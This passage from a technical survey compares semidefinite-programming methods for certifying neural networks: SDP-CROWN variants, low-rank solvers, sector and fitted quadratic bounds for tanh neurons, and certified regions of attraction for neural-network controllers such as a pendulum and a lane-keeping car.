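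Some of the difference comes from the shape of the propagated set. A weight matrix turns a ball into an ellipsoid, and SDP-CROWN encloses the ellipsoid in a new ball. For the weight rows (0.5, 0.5) and (1.5, −0.5), the unit disc becomes an ellipse with half-axes of 1.62 and 0.62. The enclosing disc, with radius 1.62, has 2.6 times the ellipse's area. An extension of SDP-CROWN uses ellipsoids whose axes line up with the neurons and intersects them with the neuron ranges, but these sets still fit a tilted ellipsoid poorly.

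In November 2026, Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, addressed both this loss and the fixed slopes. Their method lets the slopes vary freely, gives each neuron its own multiplier λ_i, and keeps the tilted ellipsoid as a constraint. The proof then requires

σI ⪰ D Wᵀ diag(λ) W D,

where σ is the multiplier of the previous layer's ellipsoid and the diagonal matrix D holds its half-axes. Imposing this condition exactly would bring back a large SDP. The method instead makes σ at least as large as every row sum of absolute values in the matrix on the right, after a rescaling that it also optimizes. No eigenvalue can exceed the largest such sum. In convolutional layers most entries of WᵀW are zero, so a graphics processor can compute the sums quickly.

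On the nine retrained networks, the new method certified 2 to 11.5 percentage points more images than the original. Both methods used the same balls on these networks, so the freer choice of slopes probably explains most of the gain. The differences were larger on five networks trained without a penalty on the spectral norm.

| Network | Lipschitz bound | Survived attack | Original SDP-CROWN | New method | New method with branch and bound | β-CROWN |
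|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, normal training | 1,132 | 98% | 42% | 69% | 86.5% | 29.5% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 514 | 98.5% | 33% | 90.5% | 96.5% | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10, normal training | 325 | 75.5% | 34.5% | 51.5% | 61.5% | 24% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 632 | 63.5% | 9% | 39.5% | 49% | 12.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv4 | 446 | 53% | 14.5% | 37.5% | 42% | 12.5% |

The Lipschitz test certified nothing on these networks, and the original SDP-CROWN did worse than β-CROWN on one of them. The new method took 4 to 25 seconds per image without branch and bound. It imposed the tilted-ellipsoid constraint only on the first layer, where the ellipsoid describes the pre-activations exactly.

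### Box-shaped input sets

The original method can handle a box only by enclosing it in a ball, which removes the gain if the neurons receive the inputs directly. The smallest ball containing a box of half-width ε has radius √n ε, so for a box centred at zero the constant becomes −√n ε|φ|. This is never better than the −ε(|φ₁| + … + |φ_n|) that α-CROWN obtains from the box.

The advantage can return when the weights mix the inputs. For y₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and y₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) on the box [−1, 1]², the triangle cuts gave y₁ + y₂ ≤ 3 and the lifted SDP gave 2.41. The disc around the box has radius √2, and the weight matrix multiplies the length of every vector by √2, so the pre-activations z₁ and z₂ lie in a disc of radius 2. Then |z₁| + |z₂| is at most 2√2, so y₁ + y₂ ≤ x₁ + √2 ≤ 2.41. A single ball constraint therefore gives the same bound as the lifted SDP. For a layer of m neurons with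 d inputs and random weights of ±1, the same argument gives a bound that grows as m√d + d√m, the rate that Raghunathan and colleagues proved for the SDP.

It is unclear how far this carries over to trained networks, because both SDP-CROWN papers tested only balls, though the 2026 paper extends its theorem to boxes by giving each input its own multiplier.

Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*, tested a different compromise on boxes. They start from the triangle cuts and add selected products of two neurons' values. For each product η of values with squares ξ and ζ, they require η² ≤ ξζ, which the lifted matrix's eigenvalue condition implies for two rows. The neuron ranges supply linear limits on each product and help choose the pairs, since the method favours neurons with wide ranges and strong influence on the output. On MNIST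 and CIFAR-10, the method certified more images than a linear program and was competitive with α,β-CROWN. On a fully connected MNIST network, they also tried using the full SDP only for wrong classes that weaker relaxations could not rule out. This certified the same share of images as the full SDP alone and cut the average time by up to 86%.

### Solving the SDP with low-rank matrices

BM-Full keeps the lifted SDP but stores its matrix P as a smaller matrix U with only r columns, where P = UUᵀ (Chiu and Zhang, 2022, *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations*). This factorization guarantees that P has no negative eigenvalue. For an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, P has about 485,000 distinct entries, while U with ten columns has fewer than 10,000. Ten columns were enough in the paper's experiments.

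The problem in U is no longer convex, so a solver may stop at a point that is only locally optimal. Chiu and Zhang therefore take their bound from the multipliers. They correct it for any negative eigenvalue −δ of the proof's matrix, as was done for rounding errors in the previous section, so it is valid wherever the solver stops. The solver can also add a column to U and use the eigenvector for −δ to continue from that point.

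They ran the method with and without ranges for the hidden neurons, computing each range by linear programming. The table gives the number of images certified out of 1,000 and the average time per image.

| Training and radius | Survived attack | Low-rank SDP, no ranges | Low-rank SDP with ranges | Linear program with ranges | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, 1.0 | 774 | 757 (28 s) | 762 (47 s) | 209 (8 s) | 672 (24 s) |
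| Normal, 0.3 | 916 | 866 (21 s) | 911 (128 s) | 728 (8 s) | 797 (23 s) |
| Normal, 0.7 | 485 | 187 (30 s) | 381 (156 s) | 37 (19 s) | 124 (253 s) |

The ranges made almost no difference on the adversarially trained network, but they doubled the number of certified images on the normally trained one at the larger radius. This is evidence against dropping them from hidden layers, as B-Remove does. The times are much shorter than the 0.3 hours BM-Full took in the SDP-CROWN experiments on a network of the same shape, although the weights and computers differed.

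*(DNN)²* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, August 2026) applies the same factorization to a tighter SDP. This SDP imposes product constraints on every pair of neurons in the network, whereas Khalife and colleagues imposed them only within blocks of ten neurons. With two columns in U, the method found the exact answer in 95% of tests on random networks with two inputs, ten hidden neurons and one output. The extra constraints make the multipliers non-unique, so those the solver returns may fail to prove a bound even at the true optimum. Searching for suitable multipliers requires solving another SDP as large as the original, and Zhang and colleagues leave a faster search to future work. In their timing test, an interior-point solver ran out of memory on the tighter SDP for a network with 121 hidden neurons.

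## Output ranges of tanh networks

The experiments so far used ReLU networks, where a neuron with a known state has no relaxation error. The tanh curve has no straight piece, so narrowing a tanh neuron's range gradually reduces the error but never eliminates it.

### The local sector

Suppose a neuron's pre-activation z lies in [−v, v]. For positive z, tanh(z)/z is the slope of the line from the origin to the point (z, tanh z). The curve flattens as z grows, so this slope falls steadily from 1 near the origin to tanh(v)/v at z = v. Since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), the slopes on the negative side are the same. The neuron therefore satisfies

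(y − αz)(z − y) ≥ 0, with α = tanh(v)/v.

Yin and colleagues use this local sector, and *Stability-Certified Imitation Learning for Boundary Control of Reaction--Diffusion PDEs* follows their procedure for a tanh controller. The upper slope is 1 for any range that contains zero, so only the lower slope depends on the range.

To see what the narrower sector is worth in an SDP, rewrite its left-hand side as

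((1 − α)/2)² z² − (y − (1 + α)z/2)².

In the lifted problem, this only has to be nonnegative on average. If z averages 0, the average of y can be as large as (1 − α)v/2 = (v − tanh v)/2, even though tanh(0) = 0. For small v this error is about v³/6, so halving the range cuts it to about an eighth. For an unstable ReLU neuron with a range centred on zero, halving the range only halves the error.

The next table gives the largest average of y that the constraints permit when z averages 0. Both sector columns include the constraints z² ≤ v² and y² ≤ 1, and y² ≤ 1 determines the result at v = 5 and v = 20. The last column gives the lowest value that a straight line can have at z = 0 if it stays above tanh on the whole range. CROWN uses this kind of bound.

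| v | Lower slope tanh(v)/v | Global sector [0, 1] | Local sector | Best upper line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.997 | 0.05 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |
| 1 | 0.762 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| 20 | 0.050 | 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.79 |

The local sector is much tighter than the global one when the range is short, but barely tighter on [−20, 20]. For a single neuron, a straight line fitted to the range is tighter than the local sector, just as the triangle cut was for ReLU. The SDP again has to make up for this by combining neurons.

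### Ranges on one side of zero

If the range [l, u] does not contain zero, the upper slope also falls below 1. The endpoint further from zero gives the lower slope, and the nearer one gives the upper slope. For example, the sector is [0.200, 0.762] on both [1, 5] and [−5, −1]. In every case, the lower slope is the smaller of tanh(l)/l and tanh(u)/u. The upper slope is 1 if the range contains zero, and otherwise the larger of the two quotients.

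Fazlyab and colleagues' published formula for DeepSDP takes the lower slope from the right-hand end of the range when the range is on one side of zero. This is correct for positive ranges but reverses the slopes for negative ones. On [−5, −1], it gives a lower slope of 0.762 and an upper slope of 0.200. The sector inequality still holds, because swapping the two slopes leaves the product unchanged, but code that uses either slope separately, or checks that the lower one is smaller, could go wrong. The formula also divides zero by zero if the range starts or ends at zero, where the quotient should be 1. All of the paper's experiments used ReLU, so none tested this formula.

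A sector through the origin bounds a saturated neuron loosely, even when the pre-activation range is short. On [3, 5] the sector's slopes are 0.200 and 0.332, so at z = 4 it permits any y from 0.80 to 1.33. IBP gives a post-activation range of [0.995, 1.000], which is almost exact.

### Several sectors for one neuron

When the range is wide, one sector cannot closely fit both the steep middle of the tanh curve and its flat ends. Fazlyab and colleagues show tanh enclosed by three sectors. *Stability of Non-linear Neural Feedback Loops using Sum of Squares* (Newton and Papachristodoulou, 2022) suggests using two overlapping sectors for neurons with wide IBP ranges.

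The later paper *Sparse polynomial optimisation for neural network verification* (Newton and Papachristodoulou, 2023) explains how to place the two sectors. One chooses a point on the right half of the curve and draws two lines through it. The steeper line is tangent to the curve further left, and the flatter line runs to the end of the neuron's range. Reflecting both lines through the origin gives the sector for the left half.

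For the range [−5, 5] and the point at z = 1, the steeper line has slope 0.816 and the flatter one 0.060. At z = 1, the right-hand sector fixes y at its true value of 0.762, while the single local sector permits anything from 0.2 to 1. At z = 3, the right-hand sector raises the lower limit from 0.60 to 0.88, closer to the true value of 0.995. The new bounds are slightly looser at z = 0, where the single sector fixes y at 0 but the two new sectors together permit values from −0.055 to 0.055.

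Using two sectors doubles the number of inequalities. Newton and Papachristodoulou also allow multipliers that are polynomials instead of constants, which makes the proof more flexible and the SDP larger. On a random tanh network with twelve layers of five neurons, they obtained their tightest bounds with second-order multipliers in 462 seconds. With lowest-order multipliers, their method took 2 seconds. α,β-CROWN took 208 seconds, and DeepPoly, which is based on linear bounds, took 0.2 seconds. They did not repeat the test without the IBP ranges, so it does not show how much those ranges contributed.

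### Fitting quadratics to the curve

Khalife and colleagues allow constraints that are not sectors. A sector's boundary is two straight lines, but the boundary of a general quadratic inequality in z and y can be a hyperbola, parabola or ellipse, which can follow the curve of tanh. They look for a few such inequalities that together enclose tanh tightly on [−20, 20].

A quadratic q(z, y) has six coefficients. Khalife and colleagues choose them by sampling points on the curve and points away from it, then solving a convex quadratic program. The program has soft constraints that q be at least 0.01 at the points on the curve and at most −0.01 at the others. The penalty for violating them is ten times higher near the part of the curve that q is meant to follow than at the 5,000 points spread over the whole domain.

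Four quadratics are fitted on overlapping pieces of the left half of the tanh curve. Those fitted on [−4, −1.5] and [−2, 0] bound tanh from above, and those fitted on [−2, −0.7] and [−1.2, −0.5] bound it from below. Reflecting them through the origin gives four more. With the constraint 1 − y² ≥ 0, each neuron has nine inequalities.

The fit alone proves nothing, because q could be negative between the sampled points. The proof that it is not has three steps:

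1. Divide [−20, 20] into ten pieces and approximate tanh on each by a polynomial p(z). A constant is enough beyond ±6, where tanh changes by only about 0.00001. The eight pieces in between use polynomials of degree seven.
2. Compute a bound ε on the approximation error. The curve then lies in the strip |y − p(z)| ≤ ε, which polynomial inequalities g_j(z, y) ≥ 0 describe exactly.
3. Look for polynomials σ_j such that every σ_j, and also q − Σ_j σ_j g_j, is a sum of squares of polynomials.

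A sum of squares is never negative, so step 3 proves that q ≥ 0 throughout the strip and hence on the curve. This is the S-procedure again, with polynomials as multipliers. The search is an SDP, but it involves only two variables and needs to run only once for each quadratic and piece. Khalife and colleagues also verified the inequalities with the program-verification tool Frama-C and two automatic theorem provers.

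The resulting family of nine inequalities holds for every neuron in any tanh network whose pre-activations stay within [−20, 20]. IBP has a much smaller role here than in the local sector, since it only confirms that the pre-activations stay within this interval. A neuron with the range [−0.1, 0.1] gets the same inequalities as one with the range [−20, 20]. If a range extends further, one has to verify the inequalities on a larger domain before using them.

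### The benchmark on random networks

Khalife and colleagues tested the family on networks with 10, 20 or 40 inputs, two, four or six hidden layers, and 16, 32 or 64 neurons per layer. For each of these 27 architectures they generated 100 random networks with two outputs and let every input range over [−1, 1].

To measure the effect of the fitted inequalities, they solved the same SDP with only two generic constraints per neuron, the global sector y(z − y) ≥ 0 and the bound 1 − y² ≥ 0. They also ran α-CROWN, NNV and CORA. The next table shows how much wider each method's output intervals were than those from the nine-constraint SDP. Negative numbers mean narrower intervals.

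| Inputs | Hidden layers × width | Generic SDP | α-CROWN | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 × 16 | +72.4% | −1.5% | +15.8% |
| 10 | 6 × 16 | +94.7% | −24.5% | +10.7% |
| 10 | 2 × 64 | +87.7% | +2.0% | +25.1% |
| 10 | 6 × 64 | +87.7% | +10.1% | +22.4% |
| 40 | 2 × 16 | +38.7% | +2.6% | +15.7% |
| 40 | 6 × 16 | +93.3% | −13.8% | +10.0% |
| 40 | 2 × 64 | +73.0% | +18.7% | +22.7% |
| 40 | 6 × 64 | +84.4% | +24.8% | +29.1% |

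Average times for the same architectures, in seconds, were as follows.

| Inputs | Hidden layers × width | Nine-constraint SDP | Generic SDP | α-CROWN | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 × 16 | 0.59 | 0.36 | 3.35 | 0.013 |
| 10 | 6 × 16 | 3.66 | 0.65 | 23.16 | 0.026 |
| 10 | 2 × 64 | 10.82 | 1.28 | 4.03 | 0.032 |
| 10 | 6 × 64 | 300.8 | 14.6 | 22.6 | 0.108 |
| 40 | 2 × 16 | 1.65 | 0.43 | 3.80 | 0.012 |
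| 40 | 6 × 16 | 6.29 | 0.84 | 22.44 | 0.028 |
| 40 | 2 × 64 | 17.67 | 2.55 | 3.29 | 0.040 |
| 40 | 6 × 64 | 378.0 | 17.6 | 21.7 | 0.123 |

Across all 27 architectures, the generic constraints gave intervals 38.7% to 94.8% wider than the fitted family of nine constraints did, but the generic SDP took 40% to 95% less time. On the largest networks, with 384 neurons, the generic SDP took 17.6 seconds and the nine-constraint SDP took 378. Both have a matrix of the same size, so the difference in time comes from the number of multipliers. For the activation functions alone, the generic SDP has 768 multipliers on these networks and the nine-constraint SDP has 3,456.

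The generic SDP is a poor choice for these networks. CORA's intervals were at most 36.4% wider than the nine-constraint SDP's and, on average, narrower than the generic SDP's on every architecture, and CORA never took more than 0.13 seconds. On the ReLU networks for collision avoidance, by contrast, CORA had by far the widest intervals. One likely reason for the difference is that CORA and α-CROWN both fit their approximation of tanh to each neuron's own range, while the generic SDP does not use those ranges.

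Whether α-CROWN or the nine-constraint SDP gives tighter intervals depends mainly on the width of the network. With 16 neurons per layer, α-CROWN's intervals were 7.9% narrower on average, and up to 24.5% narrower on networks with six hidden layers. The SDP was tighter on nearly all architectures from 32 neurons per layer, and on all of them with 64, where α-CROWN's intervals were up to 26.6% wider. This is consistent with the earlier results for wide ReLU layers. Run times are harder to compare because α-CROWN ran on a graphics processor and the other methods ran on a desktop processor.

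The benchmark does not measure how much local sectors would help, because its baseline used the global sector for every neuron, even though Khalife and colleagues had an IBP range for each one. Using local sectors instead would have added no multipliers and almost no computation. The single-neuron table suggests that the gain could be large if most ranges were close to [−1, 1] and small if they were close to [−20, 20], but the paper reports only that all of them lay within [−20, 20]. The SDP can also combine local sectors with the fitted inequalities, which would tighten the description of neurons with short ranges.

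### A trained controller

Random weights may also exaggerate the advantage over α-CROWN. Khalife and colleagues applied the same nine constraints to a trained tanh controller for a fixed-wing aircraft, with 27 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 neurons and four outputs. Over 360 output directions, the SDP's bounds were on average 1.2% tighter than α-CROWN's and 6.4% tighter than NNV's. The SDP took 28.5 seconds in total, compared with 3.6 for α-CROWN and 18.6 for NNV.

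On random networks with the same hidden layers and 40 inputs, α-CROWN's intervals were 18.7% wider. One controller is too little evidence to say that the advantage disappears after training, but here eight times the computation brought almost no improvement. The SDP took about 0.08 seconds per direction, while each SDP for random networks of this depth and width took more than 30 times as long. The paper does not explain the difference.

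### Saturation and a locally tightened sector

Khalife and colleagues compared fitted inequalities with a local sector in one example, which involves no neural network. The function is saturation, which leaves numbers between −1 and 1 unchanged and clips others to the nearer limit. It resembles tanh with sharp corners. Because it consists of three straight pieces, they could verify the inequalities on its exact graph. They fitted two quadratics on the left half of [−5, 5] and reflected them to get two more. Adding 1 − y² ≥ 0 makes five constraints.

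The example is an active car suspension whose control force saturates at 100 newtons. The task is to find the smallest ellipsoid of states that the system never leaves. The baseline bounds the dead zone, the part of the signal that saturation cuts off, with a sector narrowed to the relevant range.

The fitted constraints gave an ellipsoid that lies inside the baseline's. The objective, −log det of the ellipsoid's matrix P, fell from the baseline's 41.73 to 30.95 for the full augmented state, and from 14.60 to 9.71 for a projection of it. If the ellipsoid is the set xᵀPx ≤ 1, as is usual, its volume is proportional to 1/√(det P), so the fitted constraints reduce the volume by a factor of about 220 in the augmented space and about 11.5 in the projection.

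Part of this gain may come from the bound 1 − y² ≥ 0. On [−5, 5], the local sector for saturation is [0.2, 1], so at z = 3 it permits any y from 0.6 to 3. The bound lowers the upper limit to the true value of 1 without any fitting. A baseline with the local sector and this bound would show how much the fitted curves add.

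## Neural-network controllers: the certified region of attraction

A controlled system's region of attraction is the set of states from which it returns to its equilibrium, such as a pendulum standing upright at rest. Bounding the controller's commands over a fixed set of states does not show that the system will return. The region usually cannot be determined exactly, so the aim is to find a set of states that provably lies inside it. Yin and colleagues showed how to do this with local sectors in 2020 and published the journal version in 2022.

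### The loop and its equilibrium

Let the state x change in discrete steps, x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k), where the network computes the command u(k) = π(x(k)). At an equilibrium x\*, the command π(x\*) keeps the state at x\*. Passing x\* through the network gives every neuron i an equilibrium pre-activation z_i\* and post-activation y_i\*.

The proof of convergence uses a Lyapunov function, which is zero at the equilibrium, positive elsewhere and smaller after every step. Yin and colleagues choose V(x) = (x − x\*)ᵀP(x − x\*), where P has only positive eigenvalues. The states with V(x) ≤ 1 form an ellipsoid around x\*. If V falls by a fixed fraction at each step from every state in the ellipsoid, every trajectory that starts there stays inside and converges to x\*.

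The sectors must pass through the equilibrium as well. Suppose a tanh neuron has z\* = 1 and the range [0.4, 1.6]. A sector through the origin has slopes 0.58 and 0.95 on this range, so at z = 1 it permits any y from 0.58 to 0.95. The constraints would then allow the command to differ from π(x\*) even at x\*, and nothing could be proved about convergence to that point. An offset sector bounds the deviations Δz = z − z\* and Δy = y − y\* instead:

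(Δy − αΔz)(βΔz − Δy) ≥ 0.

This forces Δy to be zero when Δz is zero. Its slopes are the slopes of lines from the equilibrium point to other points on the curve. In the example, they run from 0.27 at the upper end of the range to 0.64 at the lower end. For tanh, Yin and colleagues give a formula for the lower slope, which is the smaller of the two end slopes. They use 1 as a simple upper slope, which can be tightened.

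### A box for the neurons and an ellipsoid for the states

Global sectors cannot certify that a network stabilizes an unstable system. The sector [0, 1] permits Δy = 0 for every neuron at every step, so it allows a controller whose command never changes. An SDP with these sectors can succeed only if the system returns to equilibrium under a constant command. A local sector with a positive lower slope excludes such a controller because it forces the neurons to respond to the state.

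The method has five steps:

1. Choose a half-width δ and assume that every first-layer pre-activation stays within δ of its equilibrium value. These intervals form a box.
2. Propagate the box through the remaining layers by IBP.
3. Compute an offset sector for each neuron from its range.
4. Look for a matrix P and nonnegative multipliers λ_i such that V(x(k+1)) − V(x(k)) + Σ_i λ_i(Δy_i − α_iΔz_i)(β_iΔz_i − Δy_i) is negative for all deviations of the state and the post-activations, unless they are all zero.
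5. Require W_i P⁻¹ W_iᵀ ≤ δ² for every first-layer neuron, where W_i is its row of weights.

The left side of the last inequality is the square of the largest deviation of z_i on the ellipsoid. Step 5 therefore keeps the ellipsoid inside the set of states where the assumption in step 1 holds. Both conditions can be written as LMIs in P and the multipliers, so a single SDP can impose both.

The sectors hold only near the equilibrium, and the proof uses them to show that the state stays near it. This is not circular, because the proof establishes that the sectors hold at each time step before using them. Suppose x(k) is in the ellipsoid. The first-layer pre-activations are linear functions of x(k), so step 5 places them in the box without using any sector. The network has no memory, so all its sectors are then valid at time step k. They imply that V(x(k+1)) is below V(x(k)), so x(k+1) is also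 in the ellipsoid, and the same reasoning applies at the next time step.

A system with one state and one neuron shows what each condition contributes. Let x(k+1) = 1.5x(k) − tanh(x(k)). Without the tanh term, the state would grow by half at every step. For |x| ≤ 1.5, tanh lies in the sector [0.6, 1]. Writing y for tanh(x), the identity

(1.5x − y)² = 0.81x² − 4.5(y − 0.6x)(x − y) − 3.5(y − 0.6x)²

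shows that the next state is at most 0.9 times as far from zero. With V(x) = x²/1.5², the ellipsoid is the interval [−1.5, 1.5], exactly the set on which the sector is valid.

The function V(x) = x²/100² also satisfies the condition in step 4, with the multiplier scaled down to match. Multiplying P and all the multipliers by the same positive number leaves that condition true, so it restricts the ellipsoid's shape but not its size. Without step 5, one could certify every state, which would be false here because x = 2 leads to 2.04 and the state then keeps moving away from zero.

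### How wide to make the box

In the one-neuron example, the trade-off between tight sectors and room for the ellipsoid works out as follows for the range [−δ, δ].

| Half-width δ | Sector | Largest permitted ratio of next state to current state | Certified states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | [0.92, 1] | 0.58 | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| 1 | [0.76, 1] | 0.74 | −1 to 1 |
| 1.5 | [0.60, 1] | 0.90 | −1.5 to 1.5 |
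| 1.9 | [0.50, 1] | 0.997 | −1.9 to 1.9 |
| 2 | [0.48, 1] | 1.02 | none |

The true region of attraction extends to about ±1.915, where tanh(x) = x/2. Widening the box enlarges the certified interval almost to that limit, but widening it further makes the proof fail altogether.

With several states, the widest feasible box need not give the largest ellipsoid. The SDP also determines the ellipsoid's proportions, and the looser sectors of a wider box make some proportions infeasible. Near the largest feasible half-width, few shapes remain, and they may fit the box badly. Yin and colleagues therefore suggest a grid search that gives all first-layer neurons the same half-width, solves one SDP for each value, and keeps the largest ellipsoid. Each SDP minimizes the trace of P as a convenient substitute for maximizing volume.

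### A pendulum and a car

Yin and colleagues tested the method on two controllers trained by reinforcement learning, each with two layers of 32 tanh neurons. One balances an inverted pendulum. Gravity enters its equations through sin θ, which is not linear, so they bound the difference θ − sin θ with a local sector, which is [0, 0.087] for angles up to 0.73 radians. They also use a local sector for the motor's torque limit of 0.7 newton-metres. Its lower slope is 0.7 divided by the IBP bound on the command's magnitude.

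The SDP must keep the ellipsoid inside both the angle range and the neurons' box. With a half-width of 0.1, the first-layer sector is [0.997, 1], so these neurons are almost linear. The certificate covers no angle beyond 0.73 radians, although the motor is strong enough to hold the pendulum still at angles up to about 1.26 radians.

The other controller steers a car along a lane at 28 metres per second. The car's four states are its distance from the lane edge, its heading error, and their rates of change. The steering angle saturates at π/6 radians, and the analysis allows for unknown actuator dynamics that change the steering signal by up to 10%. Yin and colleagues set the half-width to 0.6, which gives first-layer sectors of [0.90, 1]. They ran the SDP first with sectors alone and then with extra constraints that link successive time steps.

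These extra constraints exclude behaviour that sectors permit. At z = 0.5, the sector [0.90, 1] allows any y between about 0.45 and 0.5. The post-activation could therefore jump from one end of this interval to the other while the pre-activation hardly moved. Slope bounds forbid that. If all slopes lie in [m, 1], then a_k = y_k − m z_k and b_k = z_k − y_k both rise or stay level as z_k increases. With b₋₁ = 0, it follows that

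a₀(b₀ − b₋₁) + a₁(b₁ − b₀) + … + a_N(b_N − b_{N−1}) ≥ 0

for every N. To see why, treat a as a function of b. It never decreases, so it is the slope of a convex function F whose minimum is F(0) = 0. Each term in the sum is at least F(b_k) − F(b_{k−1}), and these differences add up to F(b_N), which cannot be negative. The constraint applies to the running total, so individual terms may be negative. Control theorists call it an off-by-one constraint.

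| | Sectors only | With off-by-one constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Trace of P at half-width 0.6 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| Determinant of P⁻¹ at half-width 0.6 | 3.2 × 10⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁶ |
| Largest feasible half-width | 0.67 | 1.4 |
| First-layer sector at that half-width | [0.87, 1] | [0.63, 1] |

Here P is the block for the car's four states. The ellipsoid's volume is proportional to the square root of the determinant of P⁻¹. The paper instead describes the determinant itself as proportional to the volume. The extra constraints therefore increased the certified region's volume by a factor of about 1.85, not 3.4, which is an increase of about 17% per dimension.

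The change in the feasible half-width may matter more. With off-by-one constraints, the SDP remains feasible with first-layer sectors almost three times as wide. Raising the half-width from 0.67 to 1.4 slightly more than doubles the permitted set of states in every direction, which multiplies its four-dimensional volume by 19. It is unknown how much of the added volume the ellipsoid could fill, because Yin and colleagues report regions only for a half-width of 0.6, which may not be the best value for either version.

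The constraints make the computation much larger because the Lyapunov function has to include b_{k−1} for every neuron, which adds 64 states. Leaving aside the actuator uncertainty, P grows from a 4 × 4 matrix with 10 distinct entries to a 68 × 68 matrix with 2,346. The paper gives no running times. Replacing IBP with linear bound propagation might tighten the second layer's sectors with less computation, but Yin and colleagues did not try it. The first layer would not benefit, since its ranges are chosen rather than computed.

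### One sector for the whole controller

*Local Stability and Region of Attraction Analysis for Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Montazeri Hedesh, Wafi and Siami, 2025) avoids the SDP by enclosing the entire controller in one sector. The method applies to continuous-time positive systems, whose states, such as concentrations or population sizes, stay nonnegative if they start nonnegative. The controller's input is q = Cx.

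The method rests on Aizerman's conjecture, which says that if the linear feedback u = gq stabilizes a system for every constant gain g in some interval, then so does any nonlinear feedback between the two extreme gains. The conjecture is false in general but true for positive systems. *Ensuring Both Positivity and Stability Using Sector-Bounded Nonlinearity* (2024) applied this result with global sectors, and the 2025 paper uses local ones. If B and C have no negative entries, two checks on the matrix A + BgC are enough. At the lowest gain, its off-diagonal entries must not be negative, which keeps the system positive, and at the highest gain, all its eigenvalues must have negative real parts, which makes the system stable.

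To find the two gains for a network without biases, Montazeri Hedesh and colleagues first compute every neuron's range by interval arithmetic. They then propagate a lower and an upper bound, each a multiple of q, through the layers. A negative weight swaps the two bounds. If a neuron's range lies on one side of zero, the method scales the bounds by the neuron's local sector slopes. If the range contains zero, the method uses slope 1 and the absolute values of the bounds, so narrowing the range does not tighten the bounds at that neuron until the range no longer contains zero.

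Unlike these bounds, those from CROWN and IBP can permit a nonzero command at q = 0, because CROWN's lines generally include a constant term and an IBP interval consists of constants. Permitting one rules out a proof of convergence to zero, for the same reason that made offset sectors necessary. Montazeri Hedesh and colleagues plot their sector beside the CROWN and IBP bounds to show the difference in shape, but they give no numerical measure of tightness, so the comparison does not establish that their bounds are narrower.

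Their example is an unstable system with two states:

A = [−7, 5; 6, 1], B = [1; 2], C = [1, 1].

The checks require a gain between −3 and −1.276. For a network trained to imitate a conventional controller, the upper gain bound reached −1.276 when the range of q was [0, 12.2]. This range corresponds to the box in the per-neuron method, and a trajectory that starts in the range may still leave it.

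The weighted sum of the states v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ defines a region that trajectories cannot leave. For suitable positive weights, this sum never increases while q is in the interval. Since q = x₁ + x₂, q can then never exceed its starting value multiplied by the ratio of the larger weight to the smaller. In the example, the smaller weight is 0.42 times the larger, so q stays in the interval if it starts at or below 0.42 × 12.2 = 5.12.

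| Method | Region reported | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-network sector | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 5.12 | 0.0005 s |
| Quadratic Lyapunov function checked at sampled points | 0.1235x₁² + 0.2646x₁x₂ + 0.3919x₂² ≤ 32 | 5.45 s |
| Per-neuron constraints with an SDP | a smaller ellipse | 1.03 s |

The whole-network method was about 2,000 times faster than the SDP, and Montazeri Hedesh and colleagues conclude that it also certifies a larger region. The comparison of regions is less clear than the speed advantage. They do not state the box width they used for the SDP, which affects the size of its ellipse. The ellipse also includes states with negative coordinates, whereas the bound of 5.12 applies only to nonnegative states, where it describes a triangle of area 13.

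The largest region in the table is an estimate, not a certificate. The algorithm samples points on the boundary of each candidate ellipse and checks that the Lyapunov function is decreasing there, so it can miss a point between samples where the function does not decrease. The sector condition cannot certify the whole reported ellipse either, because it holds only up to q = 12.2 and the ellipse contains the state (16, 0), where q = 16.

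This method has the same box-width trade-off. At the widest interval, the upper gain is at the limit of stability, so the weights v₁ and v₂ must be far apart. If the upper gain were −1.5 on [0, 10], the ratio of the weights would rise to 0.57 and the certified limit to 5.7. A narrower interval could therefore certify more states if the network's gain bound falls quickly enough as the interval narrows.

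Using one sector for the whole network also discards information that the per-neuron method keeps. Suppose a first-layer neuron has the sector [0.76, 1] and feeds two almost linear second-layer neurons whose contributions to the command cancel. The SDP has a variable for the first neuron's post-activation, so the contributions cancel whatever value it takes. The whole-network method bounds each contribution separately between 0.76q and q, so their difference can range from −0.24q to 0.24q. Such errors can build up from layer to layer, much as they do in IBP. However, the stability check does not grow with the number of neurons, because its matrices have only as many rows as the system has states.

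A follow-up, *Delay Independent Safe Control with Neural Networks*, extends the approach to uncertain systems and delays. Its conditions do not depend on the length of a delay, so one check covers every length, whereas the SDP must be solved again whenever the delay changes. It also allows biases, by dividing each bias by a bound on the inputs to turn it into a gain. For a nonzero bias, that gain grows without limit as the inputs approach zero, so the sector is of little use near the equilibrium, where convergence has to be proved.

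### Certificates during training, and a reaction–diffusion process

A controller trained without regard to stability may have no certificate at any box width. Yin, Seiler and colleagues (2020), in *Imitation Learning with Stability and Safety Guarantees*, include the certificate in training by teaching the network to imitate an expert controller while trying to enlarge the certified ellipsoid. They base the box on the state's safety limits and propagate it through all the layers. Keeping the ellipsoid inside this box then proves both that the sectors are valid and that the system stays within those limits.

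The sectors depend on the network's weights, so the joint problem is not convex. The algorithm alternates between gradient steps on the network and an SDP for the certificate, with a penalty on any mismatch between the two. On a similar car model, giving the region five times as much weight in training raised the determinant of P⁻¹ from 543 to 663, making the ellipsoid about 10% larger, but the network followed the expert less closely.

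When the algorithm stopped in these tests, mismatches of 0.14 and 0.08 remained for the two car controllers and 0.17 for a pendulum. Strictly, the certificate therefore applies to a slightly different controller from the trained one. Solving the SDP again with the finished weights would show whether the trained controller can be certified, but the published algorithm does not include this step.

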